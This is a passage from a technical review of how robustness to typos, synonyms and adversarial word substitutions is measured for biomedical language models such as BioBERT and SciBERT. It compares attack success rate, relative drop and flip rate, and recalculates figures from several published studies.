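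D = 1 − A_attack / A_clean = 1 − (1 − s) = s

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines its measures this way, with attacks only on items that the model first classifies correctly. Moradi and Samwald also define an attack as starting from a correctly labelled text. If their program followed that definition, HotFlip's success rate against BioBERT on MedNLI was 25.2%, or about 307 of 1,217 pairs.

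Wang and colleagues report accuracy and attack success separately, which makes it possible to check the equation against their results. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and its clean accuracy was 92.09%. They then attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, another word-replacement attack.

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Relative drop, calculated | Success rate, reported |
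|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 6.32% | 93.14% | 93.14% |
| TextBugger | 30.37% | 67.02% | 67.02% |
| PWWS | 13.78% | 85.04% | 85.03% |

The difference of 0.01 in the last row comes from rounding. Wang and colleagues also report an average PDR of 81.73% for this model, which is the mean of the three success rates. PDR adds no information beyond the success rates in this set-up, although they present it as an additional measure for comparing defences.

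### When wrong answers become right

The two measures differ when researchers alter the whole test set in advance, as Araujo and colleagues did. The altered set includes items that the model originally got wrong. The model may get some of these right after the change, which would offset part of the loss in accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 clinical notes and gets 850 right. After someone adds typing errors to all the notes, the model gets 170 of those 850 wrong and 30 of the other 150 right.

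| | Right on altered notes | Wrong on altered notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on original notes | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Wrong on original notes | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate is 170 / 850 = 20%. Accuracy falls from 85% to 71%, so the relative drop is 14 / 85 = 16.5%.

To get the general formula, let A be clean accuracy, b the share of right answers that the model loses, and g the share of wrong answers that become right. After the alteration, the model's correct answers are the ones it kept plus the ones it gained:

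A_attack = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)g

Subtracting this from A and dividing by A gives

D = b − g(1 − A)/A

In the example, b is 170 / 850 = 0.20 and g is 30 / 150 = 0.20, so D = 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.165. If g is zero, the last term is also zero and D again equals the attack success rate; otherwise, D is smaller than the attack success rate.

The size of the gap depends on (1 − A)/A, the number of wrong answers for each right one. For a model with 95% clean accuracy this is about 0.05, so gains hardly matter. At 55% it is 0.82, and a model with the same b and g as in the example would have a relative drop of only 3.6%, even though it also lost a fifth of its right answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that revise their own answers. Its "HarmRate" and "RecoveryRate" correspond to b and g, and the same rates can raise or lower accuracy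 depending on the model's initial accuracy.

There is some reason to expect g to be substantial when a change is not designed to cause errors. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examines quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. About as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so most of the changes did not affect overall accuracy. The paper's explanation is that models usually choose their wrong answers by a narrower margin than their right ones, so a small disturbance changes the wrong answers more easily. Quantization alters the model rather than the text, but the same explanation could apply to random typing errors.

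Clean and after-attack accuracy alone are not enough to work out b, the number of right answers lost. If accuracy on 1,000 notes falls from 85% to 71%, the model might have lost 140 right answers and gained none, or lost 290 and gained all 150 that it originally got wrong. The attack success rate could therefore be anywhere from 16.5% to 34.1%. Narrowing it down requires the model's answer to each note before and after the change, or separate totals for gains and losses. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), a study of software that removes identifying details from clinical notes, reports "net loss" and "losses only" separately for this kind of test, and states that a positive loss means worse performance.

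### Flip rate

Flip rate is the share of all answers that change, whether or not they were right:

flip rate = (number of items with a different answer after the change) / N

It includes a kind of change that neither D nor the attack success rate counts, from one wrong answer to another. If h is the share of originally wrong answers that change to a different wrong answer, then

flip rate = A × b + (1 − A)(g + h)

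In the example of the 1,000 notes, 170 + 30 = 200 answers changed between right and wrong. With only two possible labels, a wrong answer cannot change to a different wrong one, so the flip rate is exactly 20%. (It equals the attack success rate here only because b and g are equal.) With three or more labels, any of the 120 notes that stayed wrong could also have changed label, so the flip rate could be as high as 32%.

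A model can have a high flip rate and no drop in accuracy. *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that with two possible answers, the flip rate depends on the sum of gains and losses, while the change in accuracy depends on their difference. If the answers for 100 notes had changed from right to wrong and those for another 100 from wrong to right, accuracy would have stayed at 85%, but one answer in five would have changed.

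Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, report both measures for generative models. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets and put a false health claim before each question, with a warning that evidence did not support the claim. Two of the models each changed about 19.5% of their answers but lost different amounts of accuracy.

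| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with false claim | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 6.0 points | 10.0% | About 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 66.0% | 58.0% | 8.0 points | 12.1% | About 19.5% |

These averages don't establish Zhao and Yang's conclusion that GPT-4.1-Nano changed more correct answers while Qwen more often switched from one wrong answer to another. Each model changed about 58 of its 300 answers. Qwen's net loss of 18 correct answers could mean anything from 18 losses and about 40 switches between wrong answers to about 38 losses and 20 gains. GPT-4.1-Nano's net loss was 24, so by the same reasoning it lost between 24 and about 41 correct answers. The ranges overlap, so Qwen may even have lost more correct answers than GPT-4.1-Nano, and only a count of each kind of change would show which model lost more.

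Flip rate has the practical advantage of not requiring correct labels. A hospital could run a model on its own notes, add typing errors, run it again and count the changed answers, without paying clinicians to label anything. But the hospital would not learn whether the new answers were better or worse than the old ones, and a model that always gave the same answer would have a flip rate of zero.

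Ashury-Tahan and colleagues extend the idea to many versions of each item. Their main measure is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer under all 24 combinations of wording, added noise and settings. They chose it because it uses only the model's outputs, which makes it less dependent on accuracy than PDR. With two versions, it equals one minus the flip rate. Adding versions can lower the share but never raise it, so results based on different numbers of versions are not comparable.

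### F1, correlation and other scores

Researchers often use scores other than accuracy in the formula for D, but the result may then no longer be the share of correct answers lost.

Micro-averaged F1 causes no difficulty on PubMed-RCT, where it equals accuracy, so D has its ordinary meaning there.

Unlike the relative drop in accuracy, the relative drop in F1 for entity recognition can differ from the share of correct answers lost. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 disease names, and a model marks 100 mentions, of which 80 are correct. Precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. On the altered notes, the model marks 80 mentions, of which 60 are correct. Precision is now 75%, recall 60% and F1 66.7%. F1 has dropped by 16.7% in relative terms, but the model finds 25% fewer disease names. The drop in F1 is smaller because the model also marks fewer mentions, so its precision falls only slightly.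 For a task such as finding every adverse drug reaction in a record, the relative drop in recall would be more informative.

A correlation is even less like a count of correct answers. On MedSTS, where models rate the similarity of sentence pairs, HotFlip's misspellings reduced BioBERT's Pearson correlation with human ratings from 86.0 to 65.9 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The formula gives a relative drop of 23.4%, but that doesn't mean 23.4% of the ratings became wrong. The figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Statisticians often square a correlation to get the share of variation that a straight line explains, and here the square falls from 0.74 to 0.43, a relative drop of 41% for the same ratings. Ratings also have no natural attack success rate unless researchers first decide how large a change counts as an error.

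For generated text, the score may be a poor guide to quality. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, calculate PDR from ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording a model reproduces in order. In their tests on summarising PubMed articles, one model trained with their own method had a PDR of 0.32 under typing errors and deleted words, compared with 0.13 and 0.05 when trained with two other methods. Yet with their method, the model's summaries changed far less when the input changed. Li and colleagues suggest that part of the drop may reflect valid paraphrases, which score lower on ROUGE because their words differ from the reference.

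### Negative values

D is negative when a model scores higher on the altered texts than on the originals. In the earlier formula, this means the answers gained, g(1 − A), outnumber the answers lost, bA. This can't happen when an attack program alters only items the model answered correctly, because there are no wrong answers to correct. A negative D in a classification test therefore means that the altered texts included some the model originally got wrong.

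In Zhao and Yang's study, Qwen's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 63% to 65% after the false claims were added, a relative drop of −3.2%. With 100 questions, this is a net gain of two correct answers, which could easily be chance.

Prompts altered to mislead one model can raise another's accuracy, which makes the PDR negative. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to attack GPT-4 directly, so they tested it with prompts altered to mislead ChatGPT. On MNLI, a general-language inference dataset, GPT-4 had an average PDR of −0.03. They found much larger negative values when they tested Vicuna, a weaker model, with prompts altered to mislead a T5 model. One attack gave an average PDR of −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67.

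Such extreme values come from low clean scores. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so D can't exceed 100%, but it can fall as low as 1 − 1/A. This minimum is −25% for a model with 80% clean accuracy and −400% for one with 20%. A PDR of −1.39 means that the score became 2.39 times as high, which is possible only if the original score was below 42%. A few such values can dominate an average.

Averages can also hide gains. Li and colleagues print PDR without its sign, so readers can't tell an improvement from a loss in their tables. For one news summarisation model, they list values of 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057 for three kinds of alteration and an average of 0.0012, but the printed values average 0.0026. The reported average fits if the first two values had the opposite sign from the third and partly cancelled it out.

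Even when the signs are kept, the average drop depends on the order of calculation. Qwen's relative drops on Zhao and Yang's three datasets were 2.3%, −3.2% and 26.0%, which average 8.4%. Averaging the accuracies first and then calculating D gives 10.0%.

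## How far BERT-style biomedical models drop

Most of the measurements on BERT-style biomedical models date from 2020 and 2021. Relative drops range from about 8%, for typos in a sentence-similarity test, to almost 60%, for synonyms of disease names. The size of the drop depends mostly on the task and the kind of alteration, and much less on which biomedical model is used.

### The first test, in 2020

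In 2020, Araujo and colleagues tested two versions of BlueBERT, one pre-trained with clinical notes and one without. They fine-tuned both on unaltered BC5CDR text, separately for chemicals and for diseases, then tested them on the fixed sets of typos and synonyms. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 and the relative drops calculated from them.

| Names to find | Test text | PubMed only | PubMed and clinical notes |
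|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Original | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Chemicals | Synonyms | 73.9 (18%) | 74.1 (17%) |
| Chemicals | Keyboard errors | 70.8 (21%) | 57.8 (35%) |
| Chemicals | Swapped letters | 58.3 (35%) | 72.8 (19%) |
| Diseases | Original | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Diseases | Synonyms | 36.2 (57%) | 34.5 (58%) |
| Diseases | Keyboard errors | 36.8 (56%) | 36.0 (57%) |
| Diseases | Swapped letters | 44.1 (47%) | 46.7 (44%) |

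Two of these scores are probably in the wrong rows. For the PubMed-only model on chemicals, the 2020 paper reports 70.8 under keyboard errors and 58.3 under swapped letters. The 2021 follow-up by Araujo and colleagues reports these two numbers reversed, while all the model's other scores match. The 2021 order is more plausible because keyboard errors did more harm than swapped letters to the other model and in the disease test.

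In the 2020 paper, Araujo and colleagues also tested sentence similarity on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They altered only one sentence in each pair. Typos reduced the Pearson correlation with the human ratings from 82.9 to about 76 for the PubMed-only model, a relative drop of 8%. For the model also trained on clinical notes, the correlation fell from 83.2 to 65.6 under keyboard errors and 62.2 under swaps, relative drops of 21% and 25%.

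Replacing terms with synonyms raised the correlation instead, from 82.9 to 86.9 for the PubMed-only model and from 83.2 to 84.4 for the other, so the relative drops are −4.8% and −1.4%. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the synonym often matched a word in the unaltered sentence, or was closer to one than the original term was, which made the two sentences more alike.

This explanation is incomplete. More shared words would raise the model's similarity rating for a pair, but the correlation improves only if ratings rise mainly for pairs that people also consider similar, and the paper gives no examples of such pairs. The PubMed-only model's Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the ratings, fell from 81.3 to 66.6 with the same synonyms. Since the two measures of the same ratings moved in opposite directions, the rise may depend on a few pairs and could be due to chance.

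### Ten seeds and four test sets, in 2021

The 2021 study is more reliable for comparing models, because Araujo and colleagues fine-tuned each model ten times from different random seeds. They tested BioBERT, the PubMed-only BlueBERT and ordinary BERT on BC5CDR, NCBI-Disease and BC4CHEMD, a set of 10,000 abstracts with chemicals and drugs marked. The standard deviation over the ten runs never exceeded 1.5 F1 points for these models.

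The reported drops, relative to the original score, are 34.4% for BioBERT, 37.9% for BlueBERT and 39.6% for BERT. Each is an average over three alterations and four test sets. Recalculating from the paper's table of F1 scores gives the same figures.

| Model | BC5CDR chemicals | BC5CDR diseases | BC4CHEMD | NCBI-Disease | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 23.5% | 51.9% | 29.7% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
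| BlueBERT | 24.9% | 53.4% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| BERT | 25.4% | 54.1% | 36.1% | 42.9% | 39.6% |

The paper's text gives average drops of 37.7% for BC5CDR diseases and 16.1% for BC5CDR chemicals, but the averages for BioBERT and BlueBERT calculated from its table are about 53% for diseases and 24% for chemicals. The table is the better source to quote, since the text considerably understates the drops.

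It is not clear why models lose so much more F1 on diseases than on chemicals in the same abstracts. In 2020 Araujo and colleagues pointed out that BC5CDR contains more marked diseases than chemicals, so the program alters more of them. That can't explain the results for typos, because the program misspelled the same share of words in both tests, and BioBERT still lost 53% of its F1 for diseases and only 20% for chemicals when given keyboard errors. For synonyms, the 2021 paper offers a better explanation. The replacements for chemicals often contain the original name, as "morphine sulfate" does, while the replacements for diseases are longer and look quite different, as when "heart conduction disorder" replaces "arrhythmia".

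When synonyms replaced the disease names in NCBI-Disease, BioBERT lost only 23%, compared with 58% on BC5CDR. The share of altered words was similar in the two sets (8.6% and 9.9%), so something about the names or their replacements must matter too.

Araujo and colleagues also found that when the text contained typos, BioBERT's most frequent mistake was to label the first word of a name as not part of any name. A program that lists a patient's diseases from such output would tend to leave some out.

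### Attacks tailored to each model

In 2021, Moradi and Samwald ran adversarial searches against BioBERT, SciBERT, BioMed-RoBERTa and Bio-ClinicalBERT. They tested the models on MedNLI, MedSTS, PubMed-RCT, PubMedQA and BioText, a set of about 3,500 passages for which the model chooses one of eight relations between a treatment and a disease. They generated misspellings with HotFlip, DeepWordBug and both versions of TextBugger, and word replacements with HotFlip, TextBugger and TextFooler.

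Scores fell by an average of 21.0 points under misspellings and 18.9 points under word replacements. The table shows each model's average as a relative drop.

| Model | Original | Misspellings | Relative drop | Word replacements | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 87.4 | 66.5 | 23.9% | 68.4 | 21.7% |
| SciBERT | 87.1 | 66.1 | 24.1% | 68.2 | 21.7% |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | 88.9 | 67.3 | 24.3% | 69.7 | 21.6% |
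| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 87.6 | 67.1 | 23.4% | 69.0 | 21.2% |

These averages mix accuracy, F1 and a correlation, so they are only a rough summary. The four models differ by less than one percentage point under misspellings and by half a point under word replacements, although their training texts range from hospital notes to computer science papers. Moradi and Samwald give a single score for each combination and don't report how scores vary over repeated runs, so differences this small are weak evidence for ranking the models.

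The task made more difference. Under misspellings, the average relative drop was 27% on PubMed-RCT, the sentence-classification task, and between 22% and 24% on the other four tasks. Moradi and Samwald suggest that simpler tasks are easier to attack, but this is a guess because only one of the five tasks clearly stands out.

They also conclude that white-box attacks generally did more harm than black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs. TextBugger has both versions, and comparing them supports this conclusion only for whole-word replacements. The white-box version caused the larger drop in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task when replacing words, but the black-box version did more harm in 15 of the 20 when misspelling them.

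These drops are all small for an adversarial search. TextFooler reduced BioBERT's scores by 19% to 24%, depending on the task, whereas Jin and colleagues' original version reduced BERT's accuracy on movie reviews by 87%. Biomedical models are unlikely to be that much more robust. Stricter limits on changes to the text and the difference in tasks are more plausible reasons.

The drops are also smaller than those in Araujo and colleagues' tests, which involved no search. Those tests put typos in about a third of all words and measured entity recognition, where a model can fail separately on each altered name. The difference between BioBERT's drops of 24% and 34% therefore mostly reflects the design of the two studies.

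### Changing the words around a name

The entity recognition tests above altered the medical names themselves. In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) tested whether a model still finds an unaltered name when the words around it change. They adapted TextFooler to replace only words outside the names, and built a separate altered sentence for each name. They attacked three fine-tuned copies of each model, using about 500 sentences each from NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR.

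Another attack kept the surrounding words and replaced the name with a different one of the same type, for example "clonazepam" with "lorazepam". The table shows the share of originally recognised names that the model then got completely wrong.

| Model | Other words changed: NCBI-Disease | Other words changed: BC5CDR | Name replaced: NCBI-Disease | Name replaced: BC5CDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.2% | 38.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
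| BioBERT | 20.9% | 37.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| SciBERT | 26.4% | 45.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

These are attack success rates, and each corresponds to a relative drop in recall because the attacks targeted only names the model had found.

Against BioBERT and SciBERT, 65% to 76% of successful attacks on the words around an entity name needed only one replacement. The replaced word was usually one or two places from the name and was often a verb. Rare synonyms worked well, such as "salubrious" for "healthy". Some of the altered sentences were ungrammatical, as when "implication" replaced "influence". Part of the performance drop may therefore come from grammatical errors, since judges rated the altered BC5CDR sentences about half a point lower for grammar on a five-point scale.

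Dirkson and colleagues report that the models got a further 29% to 53% of names partly wrong. For SciBERT on BC5CDR, complete and partial failures would add up to 98% of names. That is hard to believe, since a one-word name such as "warfarin" can't be partly wrong. The table omits the partial figures because they may already include the complete failures.

The 99% for replaced names sounds like a total collapse, but the attack program had up to 50 tries at each name. It drew 50 candidates at random from the names in the dataset, discarded those that changed the sentence too much, and succeeded if the model missed any of the rest. If a model misses each candidate independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 50 works is

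1 − (1 − p)^50

With p = 0.09, this is already 99%. A model that recognises more than nine in ten of the new names could therefore still produce the figures in the table. The new names that caused errors were significantly rarer in the training data than the names they replaced, so these models are likely to miss the names of newly approved drugs.

### Whether medical pre-training helps

Comparing BioBERT with BERT is the simplest way to isolate the effect of further training on medical text, but the results differ between studies. In Araujo and colleagues' 2021 test, BioBERT's performance dropped less than BERT's, by 34.4% against 39.6%. Dirkson and colleagues found almost no difference. In Mondal's tests with BBAEG, BioBERT's performance dropped more than BERT's on both datasets.

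The kind of alteration may explain part of this. The next table shows the relative drop for each alteration in Araujo and colleagues' 2021 study, averaged over the four test sets. It includes two older kinds of model, ELMo and word2vec, which they tested alongside BERT.

| Model | How it represents a word | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | Fragments | 38.8% | 33.3% | 31.2% |
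| BlueBERT | Fragments | 47.7% | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| BERT | Fragments | 49.6% | 37.7% | 31.5% |
| BioELMo | Letters | 16.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| ELMo | Letters | 31.0% | 41.0% | 31.1% |
| Biomedical word2vec | Whole words | 73.7% | 72.9% | 32.9% |

BioBERT has an advantage over BERT only under typos. Under synonyms, all the models in the table are practically equal, including word2vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector. BioBERT copes no better than the others with a second name for the same disease, even though it was trained on billions of words of medical abstracts. This fits Mondal's results, since BBAEG starts with medical synonyms, but it doesn't explain why BioBERT did worse than BERT there.

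Medical training seems to help more with typos. BioELMo, which was trained on PubMed, also lost less accuracy than ordinary ELMo. A model trained on medical text may be better at inferring a misspelled word from the words around it, but none of these studies tests that.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that BioBERT beat BlueBERT because it had a larger and more varied training text, including full articles. But they used version 1.1, and if it was trained on abstracts alone, as Lee and colleagues describe, the two models had almost the same amount of medical text. A better explanation may be that the fine-tuning settings suited BioBERT more. Even on the original NCBI-Disease texts, BioBERT scored 88.7, while BlueBERT scored only 77.3, almost the same as BERT's 77.1.

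SciBERT was trained from scratch with its own scientific vocabulary. Dirkson and colleagues think this could make it more sensitive to changes in ordinary English words, and they found it six or seven percentage points more vulnerable than BioBERT when they changed the words around a name. However, when Moradi and Samwald replaced words, performance fell by 21.7% for both models. SciBERT and BioBERT were also trained on different text, so vocabulary may not explain the gap that Dirkson and colleagues found.

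### Clinical notes in pre-training

Araujo and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adding clinical notes usually made BlueBERT less robust, but their entity recognition results support this only weakly. The largest difference in favour of the PubMed-only model was 13 points, for chemicals under keyboard errors, and it depends on the two scores that were probably exchanged. In the 2021 order, that difference shrinks to half a point, and the model with clinical notes is two points ahead under swapped letters. For diseases, the two models were never more than three points apart. Only the BIOSSES result clearly favours leaving the notes out.

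Moradi and Samwald reached a more favourable conclusion. Bio-ClinicalBERT is BioBERT trained further on clinical notes, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what that training adds. The table gives the average relative drop under misspellings, calculated from Moradi and Samwald's scores.

| Task | Source of the text | BioBERT | Bio-ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | Clinical notes | 22.9% | 19.6% |
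| MedSTS | Clinical notes | 22.4% | 21.1% |
| BioText | Research abstracts | 23.7% | 22.1% |
| PubMed-RCT | Research abstracts | 27.3% | 28.1% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 23.1% | 26.3% |

Pre-training on clinical notes was associated with smaller drops on both clinical tasks and larger drops on two of the three tasks from research abstracts. Most likely, pre-training helps most on text similar to the training text. That would also fit the BIOSSES result, because BIOSSES comes from biomedical literature. The best result, on MedNLI, may overstate the benefit because MedNLI comes from the same source as the training notes. On MedSTS, which comes from a different hospital, the advantage was only about one percentage point.

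### Splitting misspelled words into fragments

Moradi and Samwald's results don't establish whether unfamiliar fragments explain why misspellings hurt the models. Misspellings lowered performance by only two or three percentage points more than word replacements did, and the two groups of attacks differ in other ways.

ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, builds each word's vector from its letters, so a misspelled word still resembles the original. In Araujo and colleagues' test, averaged over keyboard errors and swaps, BioELMo lost 25% of its F1 and BioBERT lost 36%. The word2vec model, which treats a misspelled word as unknown, lost 73%. One would expect this ordering if BioBERT's larger drop than BioELMo's came from splitting misspelled words into pieces.

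In the table of scores, BioELMo's advantage is entirely in keyboard errors, and it did no better than BioBERT under swapped letters. The paper's text, however, gives ELMo a robustness advantage of 55.3% for swaps and 6.9% for synonyms. On average, the two ELMo models with specialist training scored roughly 50% higher than BioBERT and BlueBERT under keyboard errors and 7% higher under swaps, so the percentages in the text are probably matched to the wrong alterations. ELMo and BERT also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they handle spelling.

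*CharacterBERT* (2020) reports a cleaner experiment. It compares a medical BERT model with a second model that has the same layers and the same training text, a mix of MIMIC-III notes and research abstracts. The second model uses a small network to read each word's letters instead of splitting words into fragments. Each model was fine-tuned on MedNLI ten times. For the test, each word was misspelled with a fixed probability, by removing, adding or replacing one character or by swapping two.

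On the original MedNLI texts, the letter-based twin was less than one point ahead. With 40% of the words misspelled, it was about five points ahead, so splitting words into fragments causes some of the loss. But the twin's score also fell as the typos increased, so reading letters solves only part of the problem. The twin also took longer to pre-train, 55 hours instead of 26.5.

Studies of general English also find that models perform worse on corrupted text. *CharBERT* (2020) reports that ordinary BERT's performance fell by more than 30% on misspelled test sets, and that the performance of a version with added information about letters fell least. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites five studies from 2019 to 2025 in which transformer models struggled with corrupted text.

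*The Signal in the Noise* (Hassan, Wong and Woh, 2026) argues that BioBERT is robust because it can recover the meaning of a slightly damaged word from the word's fragments and the surrounding text. The study used 103 COVID-19 abstracts that software had extracted from PDF files, with the usual errors such as stray hyphens and wrong characters. BioBERT sorted them by topic about equally well whether or not a spelling program had corrected them first.

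This is weak evidence about fragments because the sample is small and the errors were mild. In the same paper, Hassan and colleagues added artificial errors to 10,000 abstracts and tested a simple classifier that counts whole words and can't split them. Its F1 fell only from 77.3 to 76.5, a relative drop of 1%. If mild noise barely affects a classifier without fragments, BioBERT's stability under such noise need not come from its fragments. Still, the study suggests that ordinary extraction errors may do far less harm than a test set with typos in a third of its words.

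### Newer encoders

Encoders have improved since 2021, but measurements of their robustness have not kept up. BioClinical ModernBERT, the most prominent recent biomedical encoder, can read about 8,000 tokens at once, while BioBERT can read 512. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained it on 53.5 billion tokens of biomedical and clinical text. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, they compared its speed and its scores on five unaltered test sets with those of older models, but they did not test it on altered text. Nobody else appears to have published such a test.

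The older results are a poor guide to how the newer model would do. Its clinical training text comes from 20 datasets, which might make it less sensitive to one hospital's writing style, although MIMIC records still make up over 95% of that text. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 entries instead of BERT's 30,000, so it should split fewer correctly spelled words, but it will usually still split a misspelled word into unfamiliar fragments.

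The closest recent measurement is for a different encoder, SPECTER2, a model for scientific papers. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested a classifier built on SPECTER2 that labels PubMed articles by type, such as "case report" or "randomised controlled trial". The label should not depend on the disease or drug under study, so they could replace those names without changing the correct label. In one example, they replaced "colorectal cancer" with a stage IV tumour of the bladder.

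In the harshest test, Ming and colleagues replaced all such names with different ones and also deleted, inserted or swapped random words. Over 33,205 articles, micro-averaged F1 fell from 66.8 to 57.3, a relative drop of 14%. Replacing names with true synonyms lowered F1 less. The drop varied by study design. F1 for randomised trials fell by 19 points, although the words that identify such a trial, like "randomized", were not among the names to be replaced. Ming and colleagues conclude that the classifier had partly learned to guess a study's design from its topic.

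The drop in F1 understates how many correct labels the classifier lost. Precision hardly changed, but recall fell from 65.8% to 51.3%, a relative drop of 22%. The attack success rate was higher, at 25.4%, because recall also counts labels that the classifier missed in the original text but found in the altered one. The classifier kept 65.8% × (1 − 0.254) = 49.1% of all true labels, so the other 2.2 percentage points of recall came from newly found labels, about 6% of those it had originally missed.

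## Comparing models by relative drop

BioBERT, SciBERT and similar models often differ by only one or two percentage points in relative drop. With gaps this small, the choice of measure and the design of the attack can determine which model looks more robust.

### Why divide by clean accuracy

A model can only lose answers it got right, so an accurate model has more points to lose than a weak one. Relative drop corrects for this by dividing the lost points by clean accuracy, the model's score on the unaltered questions. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 generative models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, before and after replacing words with synonyms. GPT-OSS-120b fell from 86.1% to 76.4%, and Qwen3-4B from 66.0% to 56.3%. Both lost 9.7 points, but this was 11.3% of GPT-OSS-120b's clean accuracy and 14.7% of Qwen3-4B's.

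Relative drop also doesn't show how accurate a model was to begin with. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has the same 20% relative drop as one that falls from 50% to 40%, although the first model is still more useful. A fall from 99% to 97% is a relative drop of only about 2%, even though the model makes three times as many errors.

### When the measures disagree

The table shows three pairs of models whose ranking reverses depending on the measure. The BioBERT and BERT scores are F1 on BC5CDR when synonyms replace the disease names, from the 2021 study by Araujo and colleagues. The BioMed-RoBERTa and SciBERT scores are Moradi and Samwald's averages under misspellings. The last two rows come from *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* by Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), who added typing errors, deleted words and other noise to trivia questions.

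| Model | Clean score | Score on altered text | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 86.3 | 36.6 | 49.7 | 57.6% |
| BERT | 81.6 | 33.6 | 48.0 | 58.8% |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | 88.9 | 67.3 | 21.6 | 24.3% |
| SciBERT | 87.1 | 66.1 | 21.0 | 24.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 54.5 | 32.3 | 22.2 | 40.7% |
| LLaDA-8B | 18.5 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 30.8% |

BioBERT loses more F1 points than BERT but a smaller share of its score. The absolute drop is the clean score A times the relative drop D, so the more accurate of two models loses more points but a smaller share whenever

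A_weaker / A_stronger < D_stronger / D_weaker < 1

For BERT and BioBERT, the ratio of clean scores is 0.946 and the ratio of relative drops is 0.979, so the condition holds. Random variation in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the result, since by a rough calculation over Araujo and colleagues' ten runs, the gap is about four standard errors for the absolute drop and three for the relative drop. BioBERT is the better choice for processing text with unfamiliar disease names under either measure, because its F1 on the altered text is three points higher.

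Of the four models that Moradi and Samwald tested, BioMed-RoBERTa has the highest average score on misspelled text but also the largest relative drop, at 24.26%. SciBERT has the lowest score on misspelled text and a slightly smaller relative drop, at 24.18%. Both drops are calculated from unrounded averages.

LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On mathematics and science questions, it had higher accuracy than LLaMA-3, with and without noise, as well as a smaller relative drop. On the trivia questions its relative drop was also smaller, but LLaMA-3 still answered two and a half times as many correctly under noise. Yadav and colleagues warn readers to look at the relative drop and the accuracy under noise together. (They print 31.9% for LLaDA, while their average accuracies give 30.8%. They define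 the measure as never negative, so they may have counted gains as zero.)

### Correcting for guessing

Some correct answers are lucky guesses, and a model keeps about the same number of lucky guesses when the text becomes unreadable. If c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses is

D_c = (A_clean − A_attack) / (A_clean − c)

BioBERT's accuracy on MedNLI falls from 85.6% to 64.0% under HotFlip, an uncorrected relative drop of 25%. If the three labels are equally common, D_c is 21.6 / 52.3 = 41%. With two equally common labels, the same fall would give a D_c of 61%. If the labels are not equally common, c should be the share of the most common one, because always choosing that label would give that accuracy.

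The correction matters most for weak models. Kostić and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B originally scored 25.7% on MMLU, only 0.7 points above chance on questions with four options. It then lost 0.9 points, a relative drop of 3.5%, compared with 11.3% for GPT-OSS-120b. The smaller drop doesn't show that Llama-3.2-1B is more robust, because it had so little accuracy above chance to lose. The corrected formula doesn't give a usable figure either, because dividing 0.9 by 0.7 gives a drop of more than 100%. Models this close to chance are better left out of the comparison.

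The formula also assumes that a guessing model would score c on the altered texts. This is reasonable for a fixed test set but not for an adversarial search, which can push accuracy far below chance. If a model picks one of three labels at random each time, an attack program that tries ten altered versions of each text will fail to find an error in only about one text in 59,000 (3^10). In the tests by Wang and colleagues, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 6.3% on SST-2, which has two labels, and the formula would give a loss of 204%. HotFlip also searches for errors, so the 41% for BioBERT is only a rough guide.

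### Edits that should change the answer

A model that labels every MedNLI pair "follows" scores about 33% on both the original texts and any altered version. Its relative drop is zero, and no attack can succeed against it. Less extreme cases are more likely in practice. For example, a model that relies only on the word "fever" will give the same answer however the rest of the sentence changes, even when someone adds "no" before it.

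The relative drop can't show whether a model misses changes in meaning, because it is measured on edits that are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) points out that other edits do change a text's meaning, and that a model's output should then change too. A low relative drop is good evidence of robustness only if the model also responds to edits such as negation.

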